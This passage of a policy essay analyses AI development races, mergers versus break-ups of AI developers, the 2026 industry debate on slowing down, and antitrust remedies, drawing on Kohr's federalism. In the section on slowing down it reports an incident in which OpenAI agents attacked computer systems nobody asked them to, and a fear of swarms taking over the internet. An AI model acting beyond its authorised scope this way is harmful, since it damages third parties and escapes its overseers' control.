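The results change if teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. Suppose a court splits one of two developers into four, making five in total. The table shows the chance of a disaster when enmity is one half, calculated with the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues. When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. When μ is 4, capability matters four times as much.

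| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. More enmity never reduces the danger. Raising *e* from one half to 1 would raise the risk in the top left cell from zero to 50 per cent.

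The danger also tends to be greater when developers know each other's capabilities. The leader then takes only as much safety as its lead allows, which is the lead divided by the enmity between developers, *e*. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, so a disaster is 80 per cent likely.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would be the most useful way to reduce their number. They think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could forget one another's capabilities. The parts of a split developer could hardly forget what the others can do. If they had identical models and equal numbers of chips, none would have a lead, and the formula would give a safety level of zero. In this model, the near-equality Kohr wanted among states is the most dangerous arrangement.

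Real developers are unlikely to behave quite so badly, because the model leaves out much of what restrains them. It has one race with one prize, whereas the lead among real developers changed twice in autumn 2026 and the companies that lost it stayed in business. It has no customers, courts or regulators. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although a company may sell more if its AI doesn't leak data or delete files.

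Other simplifications make the race look safer than it is. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a real company in fifth place could cause one too. And if the winner's AI works, that counts as a success whatever the winner does with its power, so we can't use the model to judge whether more developers would better protect against a seizure of power.

The model would fit better if AI began to speed up AI research sharply, as Cotra fears, because a small lead might then become permanent, and the developers would be competing for something like a single prize.

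### One Western project or several

Some people want to go further than mergers and combine the leading Western developers into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, examines this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper compares one project with several, rather than three with twelve, but many of its arguments also apply to splitting up developers.

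A single project would have no Western rival to race. Hadshar and Davidson think this would help less than it seems, because teams inside one project can compete too, and governments could regulate several projects to stop them from cutting corners. Rivals also have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research so they appear more responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might get further ahead, and a country with a long lead can slow down at the most dangerous moment and still stay ahead. But China might respond by pooling its own developers, and a single project might be slower and less inventive. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, it might also find a pause politically difficult.

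Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. Rival developers have the expertise to notice when a competitor is doing something wrong, and a reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their best models, which gives the rest of the world access to those models. A single project could keep its best models to itself, and it would probably work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. The government could require the project to share its models and accept outside checks, but it could drop those requirements more easily than a company could stop competing for customers.

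A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them with. But it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to guard than several smaller projects combined. The government could also help several projects protect themselves.

Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses how uncertain this is. Hadshar and Davidson think that whether there is one project or several matters less than how well the arrangement is run. They suggest, for example, that several projects could each need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

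They also reject the view that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will favour fewer projects, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. They would limit a leader's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

Someone could accept most of this and still want a single project. If people are likely to lose control of advanced AI, developers need time above all. A project with a year's lead could spend six months testing a model without being overtaken, whereas one of five equal rivals could not. A single project would also have only one set of weights to guard. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and they accept that a higher risk could outweigh their fears about power. They also concede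 that regulators may fail to control a race between several projects, since good rules for such a new field are hard to write.

The argument for a single project depends on that project having a long lead and spending it on safety. Chinese models are usually only months behind American ones, so the lead might not be long enough. Even if it were, nobody outside the project could make its leaders spend the time on safety, and Kohr would expect them to use it for other things. A government that couldn't regulate several companies might not be able to control one enormous project either.

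### The attempt to slow down

In the autumn of 2026, the leading developers publicly discussed whether they could stop racing. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI company employees had signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", much as the model would predict. An article in Lawfare that month quoted one leading developer as saying it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

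On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and, in the incident involving Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make models safer.

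Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing whether or not others did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He warned that the second step would need government support, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.

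The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. They objected to rivals making that decision together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they didn't object to the companies asking the government for regulation either.

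A company that publicly approves of an essay has not promised to train more slowly. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, so if the companies had an agreement, it had little visible effect on Google's releases.

The companies had also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had tried to add one to a defense bill. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to limit development together.

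Critics outside the government were also suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but didn't think the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao had called the request for an exemption a ruse, but they still wanted to allow some discussion of safety, and suggested how to structure it until Washington offered better leadership.

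The critics have a point, because an agreement to slow down would probably protect whoever was ahead when it began. But they object to companies setting the pace, not to slowing down, and a government could set the same limits without letting the companies write them.

The US government chose a weaker approach. At the White House on 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

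### What one company can do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation on 30 November to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast AI could improve itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and safety.

The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on Anthropic's behalf that developers could easily game this measure. A developer could appear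 to respect the limit while it kept improving its models, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet.

Anthropic's delay shows that a company with close rivals can slow down without an agreement, though the model makes this look foolish. But the delay probably achieved very little. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Nobody can check this forecast yet, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its rivals could keep training large models. A delay by one of sixteen equal developers would presumably matter even less.

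A company can also influence others by example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but the mechanism is believable. It requires competition, because an engineer who disliked a single national project's practices would have no similar employer to go to. Amodei adds that the method works best for the leading company, which also does the most to speed up the others.

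### When restraint becomes collusion

Splitting up a developer could also make a pause riskier under antitrust law. A company can decide on its own to train more slowly, but if it agrees with its competitors to do so, a court may treat the agreement as a conspiracy. If the chief executive of a developer with four research divisions tells them all to pause for six months, that is an ordinary business decision. If a court had already split those divisions into separate companies, the same pause would require an agreement between four competitors, and their customers could sue.

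Much would depend on which legal test a court applied. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering whether they do any good. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. In March 2026, an article in Lawfare proposed that the Justice Department and the FTC say in advance that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow down needs special protection or existing rules are enough. A joint pause is harder to defend than joint research because it directly reduces what the companies offer their customers.

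A larger group of developers would also find it harder to agree. Suppose each will pause only if all the others do, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting the terms. Four developers would then have a 41 per cent chance of reaching an agreement, and sixteen less than 3 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is invented, and a pause might work without developers that are far behind. But the parts of a split developer would all start near the frontier, so the others could not safely leave them out.

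The difficulty of getting many companies to agree can be an advantage. If four companies can agree to be careful, they can also agree to raise prices, hide accidents or resist a regulator, and sixteen would find all of these agreements harder to reach.

### Kohr on federations

Kohr thought equal units could live in peace only under a federal government that could make them obey the law. In the ninth chapter of his book, he argues that such a government must be "slightly stronger than its strongest member state", and calls this "administrative arithmetic".

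Switzerland is again Kohr's main example. By his rough figures, its largest canton, Bern, had 700,000 of the country's roughly four million people. If Bern defied the federal government, the other cantons could draw forces from a population nearly five times as large. But if the German speakers formed a single unit, nobody could enforce a law on them without their consent. He concludes that the Swiss owe their union to this balance between the cantons, not to unusual goodwill or a common culture.

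Germany after 1866 had the opposite arrangement. Prussia, which would grow to 40 million people, was so much larger than the other members that only Prussian power could enforce a law on it. The federal government could therefore survive only as Prussia's instrument, and Kohr writes that the result was a greater Prussia rather than a greater Germany. He thinks a union with several giants falls apart instead. The League of Nations could control its small members, but it was helpless when Japan attacked China and Italy attacked Ethiopia. Kohr thought this was why international bodies kept appealing to their members' goodwill, and he replied that "good will has no executive authority".

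His arithmetic is too strict. He warned that Canada might break up because Ontario and Quebec held more than half of its people. They still do, and Canada is still one country, although in 1995 only 50.6 per cent of Quebec's voters chose to stay. The European Union has also lasted for decades with several large members. But large members can escape a union's rules without destroying it. When France and Germany broke the euro area's limits on government deficits in 2003, the other finance ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to fines.

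### A regulator and a few giants

AI developers are more like cantons than like Prussia in that a government can regulate them without matching their size, because it has courts and police. For example, the US government could make Anthropic withdraw its best model in June 2026 without owning a comparable one.

Kohr's warning applies better to what a regulator knows. To find out whether a model is dangerous, officials need skilled people, chips and access to the developer's systems. If they can test other companies' models only with the help of the leading developer's staff and AI, they depend on that developer as the German federation depended on Prussia. They could enforce rules on everyone else but would have to take the leader's word about its own models. Because its members joined voluntarily, the White House accord has the weakness Kohr saw in the League. Embedded evaluators would be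 an improvement if the developer could neither choose nor remove them.

Splitting the developers would make each of them weaker relative to the regulator, but it could make inspection harder. Suppose a regulator has 120 experts for four developers, or 30 for each. If a court splits every developer into four, the regulator will have seven or eight experts for each company. Each company will be a quarter of its former size, but its model will be as complicated as before. Although a small canton is easier to govern than a large one, a small developer's model may therefore be no easier to understand.

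Kohr's theory also suggests that any common limit on the speed of AI development should come from the law rather than from a private agreement among developers. He thought Switzerland worked partly because no organisation of German-speaking cantons stood between each canton and the federal government. The members of such an organisation could have acted as one large unit. Developers with a private agreement could do the same, even if its first purpose was safety. On this view, the subscribers who sued were right that each company should deal with the government separately.

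Splitting up AI developers would give the government more power over them, which Kohr's own examples show can be dangerous. He praises division as a way to make countries easy to govern, and the rulers he lists as using it include the Persians, the Romans and Hitler, who replaced Germany's historic states with smaller districts that could not resist him. Small developers would be easier for an honest regulator to control, but also for a government that wanted them to spy on its opponents. A company with $81 billion in annual revenue can afford to fight such a demand in court for years, while a company a quarter of the size might have more reason to give in.

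## What forms could a split take, and what would each achieve?

To reduce the developers' power, a government could divide the companies or their chips, or open access to their models. It could also leave the developers alone and strengthen somebody else. These measures depend on different parts of Kohr's argument, so someone who rejects one of his premises may still have good reason to support some of them.

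### Dividing a company

Splitting one developer into several competing firms is the option closest to Kohr's own remedy. Wu favours breaking up large technology companies, as does Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Detailed plans for breaking up an AI developer seem rare. A break-up could leave each new firm with a copy of the whole model.

A split could leave the same owners in charge. When the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, shareholders received shares in all 34 successor companies. John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the old company, now owned about a quarter of each new one. If a court divided Anthropic in the same way, its founders might keep 50.1 per cent of the vote in every part. To make the parts independent, the court would have to put different people in control of each.

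American law also rejects Kohr's premise that size itself is the danger. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up U.S. Steel, which made about half of the country's steel, because "the law does not make mere size an offence". A court can usually order a break-up only if a company has broken the law, for example by illegally keeping a monopoly. Three developers are within a few months of one another in capability, so none is an obvious monopolist. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before anyone could split a developer just for being too big.

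### Google keeps Chrome and its advertising business

Even a proven monopolist is hard to split. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search by paying phone makers, browser companies and others to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell Chrome, the browser through which about a fifth of American searches reach Google. Mehta (2025) refused in *United States v. Google LLC*. He held that a break-up requires stronger evidence that a monopoly came from illegal conduct rather than a better product. He also thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", since Chrome depends on Google's engineers, data storage and security systems and has never been a separate business.

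Mehta instead banned exclusive deals for six years and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He let Google keep paying to be the default because he feared that a ban would badly hurt the companies it pays. In *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, the antitrust lawyer Melamed (2025) supported Mehta's decision not to order a break-up.

A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, found in April 2025 that Google also held illegal monopolies in the technology for placing ads on websites. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and the software publishers use to offer space on it. In September 2026 she refused to order a sale, calling it "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google had told her that the exchange handles 55 million requests per second and had to keep working.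 ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reported the government's warning that Google, if left whole, could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect".

Brinkema thought that making Google's tools work equally well with competitors' tools would achieve as much as a sale, and she criticised the government for not having found a buyer. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, replies that no serious buyer could commit before examining the business, and that the government had shown Google inventing a new tactic whenever it gave up an old one. Somebody will now have to watch Google for six years, and avoiding that kind of supervision is Wu's practical argument for break-ups.

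#### How much did AI matter?

Mehta wrote that the emergence of generative AI "changed the course of this case". Tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions that they would once have typed into a search engine, and he found the AI market "highly competitive". But AI mattered more to his decision on payments than to his decision to let Google keep Chrome, which he based on the weak evidence of causation and the difficulty of a sale. *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Mehta hoped market conditions would stop Google from outbidding its competitors for these payment deals, and that he would reconsider a ban on them if competition did not recover.

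Brinkema counted AI as a reason against a break-up, because AI might threaten the market for advertisements on ordinary websites. The Justice Department had argued that AI would probably strengthen Google's position.

So far the evidence is mixed. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) reports that Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market rose from 7 per cent in December 2024 to nearly 30 per cent, while Google's share of search showed no sign of shrinking. The group wants Google to sell Chrome, and it blames Google's payments to phone makers for much of Gemini's rise. But OpenAI put its own share of the chatbot market at about 85 per cent in December 2024, so Gemini's growth has also left that market more evenly divided. The search figures are better evidence than Gemini's rise that Mehta expected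 too much from AI.

Critics disagree about who was at fault for Google avoiding a breakup. In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup* (Hendrix, 2026), Lynn accuses the judges of "cowardice". Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton blames the government for not bringing in engineers to show that separation was feasible. He points out that if AI writes code as well as Google advertises, it should make Google's systems easier to separate.

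An AI developer might be easier to divide than Google in one respect, because each part could start with a complete copy of the model and the code that runs it. Mehta feared that Chrome would be "a shell" of itself without Google's systems. Copying makes a split a poor way to remove a dangerous ability, but it would help the parts survive as businesses.

### Cases and inquiries at the end of 2026

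American enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In the third case, a judge ruled in November 2025 that Meta could keep Instagram and WhatsApp. Monopoly trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

Both sides have appealed in the search case. The government and states argue that Mehta was wrong to reject a ban on payments, and warn that "a competitive window may close" if Google can use its search profits to hold back AI competitors (MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*, 2026). They and Google have asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The Justice Department has also left open an appeal over advertising (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech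 Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). None of these cases would divide a frontier model developer, and the FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI concern consumer protection.

The European Commission has moved faster on AI but asked for less. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to let competing AI assistants back onto WhatsApp while it investigates whether Meta broke the law by excluding them. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta could face fines of up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission found that Meta's ban, and the fees that replaced it, risked irreparable harm to the market (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

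Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would get for free what many European companies pay for. This kind of remedy is very different from Kohr's, because the Commission is protecting access to customers, which can benefit a company of any size.

### Separating developers from their suppliers

The American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman recommend in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments consider keeping the stages of the AI business under separate ownership. A company that rents out data centres, for instance, could not also own a developer that competes with its customers. Google would have to separate its models from its cloud business and perhaps from its chip design. Every developer could stay as large as before but would depend on suppliers with their own interests.

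Separating AI developers from cloud companies doesn't depend on Kohr's claim that size itself is the danger. It assumes that power comes from controlling several stages of production at once, which fits the chip supply chain better than Kohr's theory does. A separate cloud company could also refuse to serve a developer that defied a court, whereas a developer with its own data centres could keep running.

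But separate companies can still become closely tied. Anthropic has committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips, according to the American Economic Liberties Project, and Google owns part of Anthropic. An ownership rule would change little unless it also covered such investments and contracts. Separation might also weaken competition in chips, because Google designs its own partly to avoid depending on Nvidia.

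### Capping each developer's share of compute

A government could instead forbid any developer to use more than, say, 10 per cent of the available compute. This idea doesn't seem to have a prominent advocate, but it follows from treating a developer's compute as the equivalent of a state's population.

American banking law has had a similar rule since 1994. It generally stops a bank from buying another if the combined bank would hold more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. Banks may still exceed the limit by attracting customers, as JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have done. A cap on compute would therefore have to cover growth as well as mergers. It would also have to count rented chips.

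Unlike a single break-up, a cap would keep working as companies grew, so the case for it doesn't need the durability premise. But a cap would need a permanent enforcer with the power to stop a successful company from expanding. It would also limit only each developer's share of the world's compute. If that compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a developer that stayed at 10 per cent would have about as much after two and a half years as all the developers together had at the start. Each developer would be much stronger compared with people who have no AI, even though the balance between developers hadn't changed.

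### Making developers share their models

Compulsory licensing would end the companies' exclusive access to their models but leave the companies and their chips intact. Forethought proposes one version, in which a leading developer sells rivals the weights of its smaller models. Howard argues for openness, which goes further because anyone can use published weights.

The Google search judgment suggests a middle course. Google has to share data only with "qualified competitors", which must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show that they plan to compete. They must also requalify every year. The government preferred to investigate companies only when it became suspicious, but Judge Mehta thought that by then the harm might already have happened (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). His reasoning applies even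 more strongly to model weights. A regulator that licensed a model to ten vetted developers would take a much smaller risk than one that ordered its publication, although only those ten would gain access.

Licensing may not be enough if the leader has other ways to keep competitors out. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly, the Bell System, agreed to license its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that the free licensing led to a lasting increase in innovation in other industries, but had no effect in telecommunications, where Bell could still exclude competitors. A developer forced to license its model might keep a similar advantage through its chips.

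### Building new competitors

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants governments, charities and companies to fund a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions enough compute and access to the best models to work at the frontier. He objects that researchers must now choose between staying independent and working on the most advanced systems. He thinks safety depends on many people being free to look for mistakes, as in medicine and aviation.

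He hopes that having less money would lead the commons to methods the largest developers overlook, but he concedes that it could not match their budgets. It would therefore be a weak counterweight in Kohr's sense. But it could train people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that own them, and a regulator with too few experts badly needs such people.

Konwinski's model is the early internet, which engineers kept open to everyone. It led to a surge of new companies, but Google also built its search monopoly on the open web. An open foundation therefore doesn't guarantee that the businesses built on it stay small.

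Countries without a frontier developer could also build one together. Some European researchers have called for a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that many countries share. It would be very expensive if Leicht's $500 billion estimate is right, but Airbus shows that such cooperation can work. European governments backed Airbus from 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, though it took until 2003 to deliver more airliners than Boeing. The result was a market with two giants, the kind of balance Kohr thought clumsy.

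### Checks at the point of use

The Cosmos Institute would leave the developers alone and give professional bodies, insurers and purchasers a say in how people use the models. Its essay draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that successfully share fisheries, forests and water. In eastern Spain, associations of farmers divide up the water in each canal and watch one another for cheating. Disputes between communities go to a water court in Valencia, which has met weekly for at least five centuries.

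Ostrom found that arrangements like this tend to last when the users govern themselves and have several overlapping ways to catch rule-breakers. The farmers also learn whether the rules work by using the water. The essay argues that oncologists would likewise learn how well AI works in cancer treatment by using it, which a central regulator could not know in advance.

A reader's comment on the essay raises the good objection that people in a profession may call a technology unsafe when they mean that it threatens their jobs, as taxi drivers might with self-driving cars. These checks also cannot affect a model that a developer uses only internally. The Cosmos Institute accepts that governments would have to handle dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights.

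### The options compared

All these options depend on at least a weak form of the opportunity premise, that unchecked power is dangerous. The last column lists the other premises each option needs.

| Option | What it divides | What it leaves whole | Kohr's other premises it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a company | Chips, money, staff and customers | The model, and perhaps the ownership | Size, division, containment and durability |
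| Separating developers from suppliers | Control over the stages of production | Each developer and its model | Division and durability |
| Capping compute | Capacity for research and running copies | The model | Size, division and containment |
| Compulsory licensing | Exclusive access, among approved companies | The company and its chips | Containment, as far as vetting fails |
| Publishing weights | Exclusive access, among everyone | The company and its chips | Containment |
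| Research commons | Expertise | The existing developers | None, unless it spreads dangerous models |
| Joint project by other countries | The leaders' share of the world's AI | The existing developers | None, though it adds another holder |
| Checks at the point of use | Authority over how people use AI | The developers and their unreleased models | None |

A government could combine several of these. For example, licensing a model to vetted competitors and capping compute would spread both the ability and the means to use it on a large scale.

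### If only one country splits its developers

Kohr expected that Germany would reunite if it were the only country divided, and that medium-sized powers left whole would become the new great powers. Both worries apply if the United States splits up its AI developers and China does not.

By the earlier estimates, a developer split in two would fall about three months behind a rival of its original size, and one split in four about six months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so splitting every American developer in four might reduce the American lead to about a month. If the gap is closer to the 93 days that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model, the leading Chinese developer would be about three months ahead. Both results depend on Chinese developers improving at the same speed with weaker American models to learn from, which they may not do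 if they rely heavily on distillation.

A three-month lead would not give a Chinese developer critical power. The American companies would still have as many chips between them as before, and their government could make them work together in an emergency. But if a Chinese model took the lead, American officials would probably face strong pressure to let the separated companies merge again. The companies would then reunite, much as Kohr expected a divided Germany to do.

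Whether this is a reason for the United States not to split up its developers unilaterally depends on what people fear most. Someone who worries mainly about China overtaking the United States would see it as a serious drawback. Someone who worries that an American developer could take control of the American government might accept it, because a Chinese company is much less able to replace American officials with its own AI. Vetted licensing and checks at the point of use would slow the best American developers less than a break-up or a strict cap, so a country could more safely adopt those measures alone.

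Both countries could agree to limit every developer's share of the world's compute, but each would need a reliable way to check the other's chips. Kohr suggested tempting the great powers to divide themselves by offering them extra votes in a federation, which their separate regions would cast, but his whole chapter on whether they would ever do it is the word "No!" Companies may be easier to tempt. Shareholders could accept a split if they expected the parts to be worth more than the whole, as Standard Oil's turned out to be. Founders who care about control would have less reason to agree.

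### One allied project instead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to bring the leading developers into one national project. The companies would work much as defence contractors do, and close allies would take part. He thought private companies could not protect their models from China. He also trusted a government with elections, courts and a constitution more than the head of a company.

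Those safeguards are real, but they depend on people inside the government who can refuse illegal orders, and AI could make such people unnecessary. They also protect Americans better than they protect people in other countries. Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought have suggested a model for giving other countries a say: Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. When it began in 1964, the American member, a private company created by Congress, held about 61 per cent of the votes. But important decisions also needed the agreement of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent, so the Americans could block such a decision but not make one alone. A later agreement limited any single member to 40 per cent.

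Rules like these could prevent one government from legally using the project for its own ends. They would be much weaker if all the chips were in the United States, because a president who lost a vote could send in troops. Members could reduce that danger by spreading the data centres across several countries, or by encrypting the weights so that several governments had to cooperate to load the model. Allies that supply essential chipmaking equipment could also threaten to withhold it, although chips already installed would keep working.

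Voting rules would also not help countries outside the project, which would have even less power over it than they now have over several competing companies. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat, and in 1971 it and its allies agreed to set up their own satellite organisation.
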